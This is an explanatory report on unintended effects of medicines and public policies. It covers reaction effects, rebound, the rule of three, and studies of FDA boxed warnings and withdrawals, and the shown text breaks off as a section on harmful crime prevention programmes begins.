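# Unintended side effects of medicines and public policies: how far they exceed what was anticipated, and what the reactions of those affected contribute

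## What an unanticipated effect is and how its size can be measured

An unanticipated effect of an action is one that the people who took the action did not foresee. For example, a painkiller may damage the heart, and a rent subsidy may push up rents. Some unanticipated effects are welcome. Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a kind of chest pain, but ended up selling it as Viagra, a treatment for impotence.

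The economist Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, traced the idea of unintended effects to Vico, Mandeville and the philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment, who observed that people with imperfect foresight often cause large effects that none of them intended. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its modern form in 1936. Several fields have since taken it up, each using its own terms: drug regulators write about adverse reactions, economists about rebound and moral hazard, and political scientists about policy failure. They disagree about how common and how large such effects are, partly because they count different things.

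### Unintended, unanticipated and undesirable effects

An effect is unintended if it was not a purpose of the action, and unanticipated if those who acted did not foresee it. Either kind can be desirable or undesirable. An oncologist who prescribes chemotherapy does not want the patient's hair to fall out but knows that it probably will, so the hair loss is unintended and undesirable but anticipated. *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* (Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop at which 14 UK policymakers, evaluators and researchers gave the British ban on smoking in public places as an example of a pleasant surprise. The ban's designers had looked only for long-term benefits, but deaths from heart disease also fell in the short term.

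Merton made part of this point himself in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which warned against equating the unforeseen with the undesirable. But his later book, *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably, as Faust (2025) notes in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, citing the political scientist Frank de Zwart. De Zwart's own article, *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), criticizes this usage. Merging the two words leaves no name for effects that officials foresaw, disliked and accepted for the sake of something else. A government that builds a dam knowing that the water will cover three villages has correctly forecast the flooding and accepted it in order to have the dam. Anyone who calls the flooding an "unintended consequence" and then counts it as a failure of foresight will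 overstate how often foresight fails, and will also excuse people who knew what they were doing.

In American politics, the phrase has moved even further from its original meaning. When Congress debated restrictions on credit card lenders in the years before the Credit CARD Act of 2009, opponents warned of "unintended consequences" and then, as Faust shows, described them in detail. They said credit would become more expensive and less available to people with poor credit scores. Since some people foresaw these effects, whether they count as unanticipated depends on whose foresight is considered, which is usually that of the people who made the decision. Those people may have heard the warning and not believed it, or they may have expected the effect but thought it would be small, in which case only its size was unanticipated.

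Intentions are harder to establish than expectations. Participants in Oliver and colleagues' workshop pointed out that politicians often keep the goals of a policy vague on purpose, and that ministers first presented the smoking ban as protection for employees, whatever else they hoped it would do. Expectations can be checked later if officials or companies wrote down their forecasts.

### Why foresight fails

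Merton traced failures of anticipation to five sources. The plainest is ignorance, when the knowledge does not exist or nobody has time to gather it before acting. Error is faulty reasoning from what people do know, and Merton attributed much of it to the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again in changed circumstances. The "imperious immediacy of interest" operates when people want the intended result so badly that they do not think about any others. The neglected consequences can be good, as in Merton's example of Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own profit but unintentionally promotes the public good. Basic values have a similar influence, because people who think an act is their duty may not ask what will follow from it. Merton took his example from Max Weber, who argued that the Protestant ethic of work and thrift made believers rich and thereby weakened the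 asceticism behind it.

His last source is prediction itself. A prediction about society can change how people act, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and the masses grow poorer. Socialist preaching then helped workers to organise and bargain for better terms, so his prediction helped slow the process he had forecast.

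A forecaster may get an intervention's effects wrong by misunderstanding its mechanism, such as what a drug does inside the body, as an astronomer may get an orbit wrong. But even a forecaster who understands the mechanism perfectly can be wrong about the outcome, because people learn of the intervention and adjust to it.

### Direct effects and reaction effects

The direct effect of an intervention is the effect it would have if nobody changed their behaviour. The reaction effect is the further change caused by people changing their behaviour in response to the intervention. Both are counterfactual quantities, meaning that they are defined by comparison with situations that did not occur.

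Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and that a new safety device would prevent 100 of those deaths if everyone kept driving as before. Drivers who feel safer drive faster, which adds deaths. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Situation | Deaths per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 1,000 | |
| Device, driving unchanged | 900 | −100 |
| Device, driving somewhat riskier | 930 | −70 |
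| Device, driving much riskier | 1,030 | +30 |

Write D(device, driving) for the number of deaths, with 0 for the situation before the device and 1 for the situation after it. The total effect then splits into two parts:

D(1,1) − D(0,0) = [D(1,0) − D(0,0)] + [D(1,1) − D(1,0)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, and the second is the reaction effect. With somewhat riskier driving, the sum is −100 + 30 = −70. The offset share is the fraction of the direct benefit that the reaction effect cancels, here 30/100, or 30%. With much riskier driving, there are 130 added deaths, so the offset share is 130% and the device backfires, meaning more people die than would have died without it.

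Energy economists call the same fraction the "rebound effect". *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) defines it as the percentage of the forecast energy saving that consumer and market responses offset. In its example, an air conditioner uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year and a more efficient model would save 10, but the new model's owners respond by using 1 more than they otherwise would, so the rebound is 10%. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC, 2007) uses "backfire" in the sense given above, for responses large enough to raise total energy use.

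Nobody observes D(1,0), the term in the equation for the deaths that would occur if cars had the device but people drove as they did without it. Engineers can estimate it from crash tests, and researchers can sometimes estimate it from drivers who do not know that their car has the device. Medicine has a better method, the double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, so this knowledge cannot change what they do.

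The split also depends a little on the order of the steps. If the device removes a tenth of all deaths however people drive, then the riskier driving that adds 30 deaths with the device would add about 33 without it. Counting the change in driving first would therefore give a reaction effect of 33 and a device effect of −103, with the same total of −70. The usual convention is to count the intervention first, and the order makes a serious difference only when both effects are large.

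A more serious ambiguity is what counts as the intervention. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a costless efficiency gain that leaves the product otherwise unchanged from an actual efficiency rule, which may also make the product more expensive, heavier or smaller. People respond to all of these changes. A researcher who compares the engineers' forecast with what happened after the rule is measuring the combined response, and should expect a different number from one who isolates the response to efficiency. Gillingham and colleagues also count a rise in energy use as rebound only if the efficiency gain caused it, which excludes a rise caused by higher incomes.

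An offset can also bring benefits. The owner of the air conditioner gets a cooler room and the driver arrives sooner, which both presumably value. Reaction effects can sometimes be anticipated. A transport ministry that allowed for faster driving and forecast 70 lives saved would have anticipated the reaction exactly.

Taxes, bans and bounties work only if people respond to them, so this report counts the intended response as part of the direct effect and any other response as the reaction. The direct effect of a ban on driving one day a week is what would happen if people left their cars at home that day and changed nothing else. Any other change in how they travel is part of the reaction. In the well-known story of the bounty on cobras, killing wild snakes is the intended response, and breeding snakes to kill is the reaction.

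### Two hard cases

By the definition above, antibiotic resistance is part of a drug's direct effect, spread out over time. The antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones survive and multiply, and after some years the drug cures fewer infections. Resistance resembles a reaction effect because the intervention causes it, it reduces the benefit, and it grows with use. But it would spread even if every doctor and patient behaved exactly as they did in the drug's first year.

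The distinction matters because the two processes call for different evidence. Selection among bacteria, like the comet, does not depend on what anyone believes about it, and a microbiologist can study it in a dish. A reaction effect occurs when, for example, patients who know that a cure is available start asking for it when they have a cold. This speeds up the evolution of resistance, and measuring by how much requires studying patients. Resistance also illustrates de Zwart's point that an unintended effect can be anticipated. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture.

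A harmful drug raises a different difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drug causes one extra heart attack a year for every 1,000 people who take it. It would cause 10 a year among 10,000 patients and 2,000 a year among 2 million. Doctors' decisions account for the difference of 1,990, but that alone does not make those heart attacks a reaction effect, because a drug affects nobody until somebody prescribes it. If behaviour had to stay exactly as it was before the drug existed, nobody would prescribe it, and it would have no direct effect, good or bad.

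It makes more sense to treat prescribing as part of the intervention and to count only other changes in behaviour as reactions, such as patients giving up their exercises because the pills seem to make exercise unnecessary. If doctors prescribe the drug to patients or for illnesses that its makers had not considered, the drug's reach is wider, but the effect is still direct. Others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, so it helps to report the risk per patient and the number of patients separately, which lets them recalculate the total.

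### The forecast ratio and the harm-to-benefit ratio

The forecast ratio is the realised size of an effect divided by its forecast size. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right. If a forecast left out people's reactions but was otherwise correct, the ratio equals one minus the offset share. It is 0.9 for the air conditioner. For the safety device, it is 0.7 when riskier driving adds 30 deaths and −0.3 when riskier driving adds 130.

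A low forecast ratio does not by itself show that people reacted, because forecasts also go wrong for other reasons. Suppose the engineers had overrated their device, so that it would have prevented only 80 deaths if driving had not changed, and faster driving then added 10. The net result is again 70 lives saved and a forecast ratio of 0.7, but the offset share is now 10/80, or 12.5%. UKERC reports that energy savings in practice generally fall short of engineering estimates, and offers people's responses as one explanation.

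The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody anticipated the effect. If nobody expected a painkiller to harm the heart, the forecast number of heart attacks it would cause was zero, and the actual number cannot be divided by zero. Substituting a small number does not help, because a toll of 2,000 is 2,000 times a forecast of one and 200 times a forecast of ten, and nobody made either forecast. Oliver and colleagues' participants distinguished counterproductive policies, which have the opposite effect to the intended one, and ineffective policies from by-products, which fall on outcomes or people outside the policy's aim. Counterproductive and ineffective policies will often have come with a forecast, since someone hoped to change the intended outcome, but by-products mostly have none.

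In those cases, the effect can be measured by the harm-to-benefit ratio, which is the unanticipated harm divided by the intended benefit. A ratio above 1 means that the unanticipated harm is greater than the intended benefit. A drug that prevents 400 deaths and causes 100 that nobody foresaw has a ratio of 0.25.

Dividing a measure's harm by its benefit requires a common unit, and often there is none, as when the harm is deaths and the benefit is hours of pain relief. Economists get round this by putting a money value on both. In one example in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2022) assumes $10 million per death avoided, so that preventing 1,000 deaths is worth about $10 billion. Such a price is partly a moral judgment, so a ratio based on it is rough. The result also depends on which goal is chosen. Sunstein observes that a measure may reduce the calories people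 eat and leave them thinner but less happy, so that it works by one standard and fails by another. A high ratio may also reflect a small benefit more than a large harm. Ten deaths give a ratio of 10 for a drug that saves one life, but 0.001 for a vaccine that saves 10,000.

### Backfire as a stock argument

Critics of reform have claimed for two centuries that it produces the opposite of its intended effect. Hirschman named this the perversity thesis and found it, in nearly the same wording, in reactions to the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. In 1833 Edward Bulwer-Lytton wrote that the English Poor Laws, which provided relief for the destitute, had become "the arch-creator of distress". In 1984 Charles Murray wrote of American welfare programmes that "we tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

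Hirschman argued both that opponents of reform constantly appeal to the perverse effect and that it is much rarer in the world than in their arguments. In support of the second point, he suggested that the claim flatters critics by implying that they see what everyone else misses. He also argued that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse tendency and correcting it. He thought partial offsets were more plausible than reversals. Seat belts, for example, may make some drivers less careful, but he considered it unlikely that total deaths would rise.

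The point about flattery concerns motives and has no bearing on whether a given policy backfired. The Mises Review, a journal on the free-market side, objected that Hirschman had classified his opponents' arguments instead of answering them, and the objection is fair for any particular policy. Hirschman said openly that he would not discuss the substance of the case against American welfare. His argument from learning is better, though it depends on someone watching and being able to change course. Oliver and colleagues' participants had doubts about both conditions. They said that costly or prominent policies gather political momentum and that evaluators often report after ministers have moved on.

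Hirschman also granted that perverse effects "do show up here and there", and later writers who share his irritation have supplied examples. Sunstein, a leading advocate of "nudges" (measures that steer people without forbidding anything or changing the price much), accepts that a few of them worsen the problem they address. He cites Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, who argue that automatic enrolment in American pension plans brings in more workers but leaves many at a low default contribution, typically 3% of pay, when they would have chosen a higher one themselves. To take an invented example, if 60 workers in 100 would have joined on their own and saved 6% of pay, average saving across all 100 would be 3.6%. If automatic enrolment raises the number to 90, all saving 3%, the average falls to 2.7%.

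Sunstein still judges perversity rare and wants researchers to test for it case by case. Faust is much more hostile to the rhetoric but also asks for evidence specific to the policy. Gillingham and colleagues looked for such evidence on energy efficiency and found little support for backfire. Backfire is therefore improbable before anyone has measured a policy's effects, but measurement can show that it has occurred.

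### Why famous failures cannot give a base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Calculating the base rate of failure requires counting both the failures and the other cases in the class, so a list of notorious failures is not enough.

Suppose that of 1,000 policies, 20 backfire, 300 lose part of their benefit, 80 bring an unexpected extra benefit and 600 do roughly what their designers forecast. An author who collects striking stories will take nearly all of them from the 20, so readers will see one backfire after another even though only 2% of the policies backfired. Readers will also overestimate how large backfires usually are, because the author prefers the most spectacular ones. Hirschman likewise observed that welcome side effects attract little attention because nobody has to do anything about them, and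 that policies without side effects attract none. Critics of social insurance, he noted, dwell on people who stop looking for work and never mention that hardly anyone will blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit.

Some entries on such lists do not belong there. Colombia's Law 200 of 1936 aimed to turn tenant farmers into owners. Most Colombian accounts held that it did the reverse, because landlords evicted their tenants before the law could help them. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that these accounts were unjust and that the law had several useful results.

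Unintended harms can also be undercounted. Participants in Oliver and colleagues' study said that officials do not usually collect data on unintended effects systematically, and that in practice evidence of such effects has to meet a higher standard of proof than evidence of benefits. Many harms may therefore go unrecorded. How often people mention unintended consequences is also a poor measure of how often they occur. Faust counted more than 1,000 uses of "unintended consequences" in public statements in the US Congress of 2007–2008 and again in that of 2009–2010, compared with fewer than 100 per Congress up to the 1990s, but this increase does not imply that laws had begun to misfire ten times as often.

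A single well-documented case can prove that a mechanism exists and show how large its effect was on that occasion. To measure how often such effects occur, researchers have to define a group before the outcomes are known, such as every drug a regulator approved in a given decade, and then follow all its members, including the unremarkable ones. This is easier in medicine than in public policy, because clinical researchers have a duty to monitor and report adverse effects, while most people who run social programmes have no such duty.

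## How often new medicines turn out to have serious unforeseen harms

Researchers can calculate how often new medicines turn out to have unforeseen harms because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records the drugs it approves and the serious warnings it adds later. In the broadest studies, between a fifth and a third of new drugs later received a prominent safety warning or left the market. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew only about 1 to 4 in every 100 new drugs for safety reasons.

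### What trials can detect before approval

A company usually tests a new drug on animals, then on a small number of healthy volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, and finally in larger trials against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA has traditionally asked for at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. These trials mainly test whether the drug works, which often takes only a few hundred patients. Most of the trials on which approval rests enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to research by Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues reported in *The Hospitalist*, a magazine for hospital doctors.

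Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken at least one dose of each of 498 medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The median for all medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017 onwards. A 1994 international guideline recommends testing drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening diseases on at least 1,000 people, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year, but gives no reason for these numbers.

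Trials also miss harms because of whom they enrol and what they record. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) reviews the evidence on a group of diabetes drugs, including Ozempic, that companies now also sell for weight loss. Many of the trials excluded people with a history of pancreatitis or a high risk of suicide, so they could not show how the drugs affect those people. Researchers may not systematically record illnesses the trial was not designed to study. Blinding can also fail, because patients who lose a lot of weight can guess they are not on the placebo, and this may affect which symptoms they report.

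### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how much harm a clean trial can miss. Suppose that each patient who takes a drug has the same probability p of suffering a particular injury. The chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a larger p would make a trial without a single case very unlikely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

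Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero, and said that it holds for more than 30 patients. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases among a million users. For a drug tested on the median number of people in Bouwman and colleagues' study, a harm that no one suffered could still have a rate of about 1 in 600, or 1 in 111 for an orphan medicine. If only 100 people have taken a drug for a year, an injury that appears after a year's use could affect 3% of long-term users.

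By the same rule, researchers would need a trial of about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of an injury that affects 1 user in 10,000.

The bound is the worst rate that fits the data, and the actual rate is usually much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using such bounds in further calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if a trial of 1,000 patients produced no case of any of 200 rare diseases, adding up the 200 bounds of 0.3% each would suggest that the drug might injure 60% of its users. The rule also assumes that researchers looked for cases, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long they searched before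 reporting none.

It is even harder to tell whether a drug causes a common illness, because some patients will get the illness without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 people who inhaled a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the rule would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

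Even with a comparison group, a trial can miss a large effect. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people on a placebo have a heart attack during a trial, and a drug raises this to 15 in 1,000. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of five cases between two groups of 1,000, so the researchers would probably not notice the effect. Among a million users, the same increase would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks. The painkiller rofecoxib, discussed later, caused harm of this kind.

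### What happened to drugs after approval

The best-known study is *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), by Lasser, Allen and colleagues. It covered all 548 new chemical drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. The researchers searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels, for boxed warnings, the most serious safety warnings that the FDA puts on a label. They counted only warnings that a drug did not have from the start. By 2000, 45 drugs had acquired a new boxed warning and 16 had left the market for safety reasons. Five drugs were in both groups, so the total was 56 drugs, or 10.2%.

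Lasser and colleagues' more famous figure is a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years. It is higher than the share of drugs already affected because most of the drugs had been on sale for much less than 25 years. Problems with a drug approved in 1998, for example, had had only about two years to emerge. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the risk in each year on the market from the drugs that have been on sale that long, then multiplies together the chances of avoiding a warning or withdrawal in each year. If 2% of drugs were affected in their first year and 1% of the rest in their second, the chance of a drug being unaffected after two years would be 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%. The estimates for later years depend on a small number of old drugs, and newer drugs may have different risks. The FDA said that the analysis overstated the problem,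 according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

Lasser and other researchers later extended the work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reported that 114 of these (15.2%) had received boxed warnings and 32 (4.3%) had left the market for safety reasons. Their article *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law intended to speed up reviews. During up to 16 years of follow-up, drugs approved after the law had 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs, compared with 21.2 for those approved before it. The researchers could not establish that faster review caused the difference.

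Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, used a broader definition of a safety event, which included the safety communications that the FDA issues to doctors and the public. They followed all 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, including biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms), for a median of 11.7 years. Of these drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals.

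Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants for serious diseases on indirect evidence such as a shrinking tumour. They were also nearly twice as frequent among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision. But drugs the agency reviewed in under 200 days had about half as many events as the others, so speed alone does not explain the pattern. Perhaps the quickest reviews went to drugs with the clearest evidence.

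Two recent studies of cancer drugs also counted the ordinary warnings and precautions on a label, which are serious but do not appear in a box. Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues (2025), in *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, examined 37 drugs that block particular molecules involved in tumour growth, all approved at least ten years earlier. The average number of ordinary warnings per drug rose from 5.1 at approval to 8.5 after ten years, and 35 of the 37 drugs gained at least one. The number of boxed warnings changed much less, rising for ten drugs and falling for four.

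In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them (69%). Most of these actions were ordinary warnings, but six drugs received new boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety communications, and two left the market for safety reasons. So at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had the kind of event that Downing and colleagues counted.

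| Study | Drugs followed | What counted | Drugs affected | Withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 10.2% by 2000; an estimated 20% over 25 years | 2.9% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | The same, plus safety communications | 32.0% | 1.4% |
| Stefanovski and colleagues | 37 targeted cancer drugs, at least 10 years after approval | New ordinary warning | 95% | Not studied |
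| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | Any of the above | 69.2% | 3.8% |

The share of new medicines found to have serious unforeseen harms depends heavily on how those harms are defined. At the high end, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reported major safety concerns for six of the seven successful treatments (86%) in its review of therapies for acute injuries. That sample is small, and the criteria included large lawsuits.

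### How long detection takes

Lasser and colleagues found that half of all withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, and half of all label changes within seven years. Their list includes the painkiller benoxaprofen, which was withdrawn after about four months, and the stimulant pemoline, which was sold for nearly 23 years before it received a boxed warning about liver damage.

The median time to the first event was 4.2 years in Downing and colleagues' study and 2.2 years in Mooghali and colleagues'. Mooghali and colleagues counted lesser warnings, which are easier to add, and followed some of their drugs for little more than four years, so their shorter median does not show that regulators have become faster. Short follow-up makes detection look quicker because it misses later discoveries. In the extended study of 748 drugs, half of the boxed warnings appeared after a drug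 had been on the market for 12 years. Among Stefanovski and colleagues' cancer drugs, 81% acquired a new ordinary warning five or more years after approval, and 24% did so after more than ten.

### Why a new warning is not a count of people harmed

All these studies count drugs or warnings, so a warning about an injury that affects one user in 100,000 adds as much to the total as a warning about an injury that affects one in 100. Some boxed warnings do not describe an injury at all. For example, the warning that Lasser and colleagues recorded for ganciclovir, an antiviral drug, was that the oral form worked less well than the intravenous form.

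A single discovery can also be counted several times. Six of the 45 drugs with new boxed warnings in Lasser and colleagues' list were ACE inhibitors, a family of blood pressure drugs, and all six received a warning about use in pregnancy in the 1993 edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*. The recorded delay between approval and warning ranges from 1.5 years for benazepril to 11.7 years for captopril only because the FDA approved captopril a decade earlier.

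Some harms were foreseen. The FDA approved alosetron for irritable bowel syndrome after trials had linked the drug to dangerous bowel inflammation, and it approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin despite signs of heart trouble and two possible deaths. Both drugs later left the market because of these effects. In such cases, the regulator knew of the danger but misjudged how common or important it was.

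Estimates of the number of people affected are much rougher. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998. They also cite a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of seven drugs, approved since 1993 and later withdrawn, that were reported as possible contributors to 1,002 deaths. The true number could be lower, because the drugs may not have caused every death, or higher, because doctors and patients are thought to report fewer than 10% of adverse reactions to the FDA.

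The rates also rise with closer monitoring. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe how monitoring one group of patients more closely can make a drug look more dangerous than it is. It can also uncover real dangers. In Mooghali and colleagues' study, the FDA had required follow-up studies that included safety for 13 drugs. Twelve of these had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Drugs that later received full approval were also given ordinary warnings more often than those that lost their first approved use (79% against 27%), perhaps because more patients took them for longer.

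The same problem affects comparisons over time. In a study of 522 drugs by Christine Cheng and colleagues (2014), reported by The Hospitalist, 81% of the later boxed warnings and withdrawals came after 2004, when the FDA strengthened its surveillance. More drugs were on the market by then, which would also have raised the number. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said the analysis could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of events.

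If doctors act on it, a new warning is also a corrective reaction, meaning a response that reduces an unanticipated harm. A regulator that stopped looking for harms would do very well on these measures, even though more patients would be harmed.

### Where the harms come from

Most of the recorded harms are direct effects, which a drug has on the body whatever the patient believes about it. Of the 81 label changes that Lasser and colleagues counted, 54 concerned damage to the liver, the blood, or the heart and circulation, or danger in pregnancy. But boxed warnings are a poor way to detect reaction effects. If patients on a cholesterol drug started eating more butter, no doctor would report it as an adverse reaction. Addictive drugs such as OxyContin, which a later section covers, are a partial exception, because their labels may warn about misuse.

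Many of the harms occur because the drug affects organs or patients its makers had not considered. Stefanovski and colleagues found that small-molecule cancer drugs received an average of 2.4 new ordinary warnings five or more years after approval, compared with 1.3 for antibodies, which bind more selectively to their targets. Small molecules often block several related enzymes, including some that healthy cells need.

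A drug's harms can also reach more people when doctors prescribe it to new groups. The FDA approved cisapride for night-time heartburn in adults, but many paediatricians gave it to infants with reflux, and 24 of those infants reportedly died. In Japan, *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* followed the official risk plans of new drugs for eight years. An average of 2.73 new safety concerns were added to the plans for drugs that gained additional approvals, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some of that difference may reflect the extra trials that a new approval requires.

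### How often the balance of benefit and harm reverses

*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) explains that the FDA leaves a drug with a boxed warning on the market because it judges that the benefits still outweigh the risks. None of the studies above measured how often a drug turns out to do more harm than good, which matters more for patients. The nearest available figure is the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, which ranges from 1.4% to 4.3%.

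Bindel and Seifert listed 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88. The list cannot be used to calculate how often new drugs prove seriously harmful, because it omits the drugs that stayed on the market. It also mixes dangerous drugs with obsolete or unprofitable ones. One manufacturer stopped selling the anaesthetic thiopental because American prisons were using it in executions.

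A drug withdrawn for safety reasons may still have done more good than harm. Few of the 32 withdrawn drugs in the extended study had offered a clearly unique benefit, so even a modest risk may have made an alternative preferable. The evidence behind withdrawals is also often weak. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that the supporting evidence consisted of anecdotal reports in 72% of withdrawals worldwide. Four of the drugs on Bindel and Seifert's list later returned to the US market. One was doxylamine, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, which its manufacturer had removed after lawsuits over birth defects that later research showed it did not cause. Another, alosetron, returned for use in women only.

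Counting withdrawals can also miss reversals, in which a drug turns out to do more harm than good. A drug may be harmful on balance to some patients but stay on sale for others, as happened with flecainide, one of the heart rhythm drugs discussed later. Manufacturers may also give commercial reasons for dropping a drug that also had safety problems. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* calls withdrawals a problematic measure because they are rare and depend partly on factors other than safety.

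A medicine's harms could also outweigh its benefits because the expected benefits failed to appear. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* compared the effectiveness of medicines in 22 studies of ordinary use with their effectiveness in earlier trials, and found no significant mismatch. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because the 22 studies had no comparison groups.

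It seems likely that a few new drugs in every hundred do more harm than good across their approved uses, and that more do so for particular patients, such as pregnant women. Every drug counts equally in these figures, but the total harm depends on how many people take each one, so one widely used drug can injure more people than dozens of rarely used ones.

### Unexpected benefits

Regulators keep no comparable record of unexpected benefits. The FDA can add a warning based on case reports, but a company that wants to advertise a new use normally has to run trials to prove that the medicine works for it. Unexpected benefits therefore probably go unrecorded more often than unexpected harms. The British policymakers and researchers mentioned earlier described the opposite bias in public policy, where evidence of harm has to meet a higher standard than evidence of benefit.

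Yan Xie, Taeyoung Choi and Ziyad Al-Aly came closest to an even-handed count of benefits and harms in their study of GLP-1 drugs, summarised by the American College of Physicians (2025). They searched health records for associations with 175 outcomes over a median of 3.7 years. Compared with patients on usual care, those who added a GLP-1 drug had a lower risk of 42 outcomes, including seizures and dementia, and a higher risk of 19. The remaining 114 showed no clear association.

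Anyone who knew that the drugs reduced blood sugar and weight could have predicted some of the 42 apparent benefits. The study was observational, and patients who receive a new drug may differ from those who do not in ways that the records miss. Ueda warns that some studies of these drugs contain serious design errors, and cites one that associated them with a 91% lower risk of death after a breast cancer diagnosis. Results on the kidneys conflict. Al-Aly told WashU, in *Study identifies benefits, risks linked to popular weight-loss drugs*, that doctors should watch for kidney problems, while *Phenome-Wide Risk Evaluation of GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use in Type 2 Diabetes* found less chronic kidney disease among patients on these drugs than among those on one of the alternatives. Ueda reports that placebo-controlled trials have found slower progression of kidney disease in patients taking the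 drugs.

The evidence on deaths is stronger, because it comes from randomised trials. *Cardiovascular and microvascular outcomes of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* combined four double-blind trials with 33,457 patients and found that the drugs reduced deaths from all causes by about 10%. Large trials like these were designed to check that new diabetes drugs did not damage the heart, as the FDA had asked companies to do since 2008.

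A drug withdrawn for a serious harm can still be useful for another condition. Fenfluramine, a slimming pill, left the US market in 1997 because it damaged the heart. It has since returned as a treatment for Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy.

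## How often public programmes and regulations miss their forecasts or do harm

Governments do not license public programmes as the FDA licenses drugs, so nobody has a complete list of them to follow, and researchers have studied particular groups instead. Reviews of crime prevention programmes suggest that about 3 or 4 in 100 leave their participants measurably worse off. Reviews comparing official forecasts for regulations and public investments with what happened show that large errors are common.

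### How often crime prevention programmes increase crime

In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) examined 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a network that gathers rigorous evaluations of social programmes, including unpublished ones. The reviews covered 574 studies and 645 effect sizes, which measure how far a treated group's results differed from a control group's.

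Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful if the participants offended more than the control group and the difference was statistically significant. They used each study's latest follow-up and, where available, its overall measure of offending. By this criterion, 22 effects (3.4%) were harmful, 232 (36%) were beneficial and 391 (61%) were too small or uncertain to count as either. The harmful effects came from 22 different studies, or 3.8% of all the studies.

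| Type of programme | Effects | Beneficial | No clear effect | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
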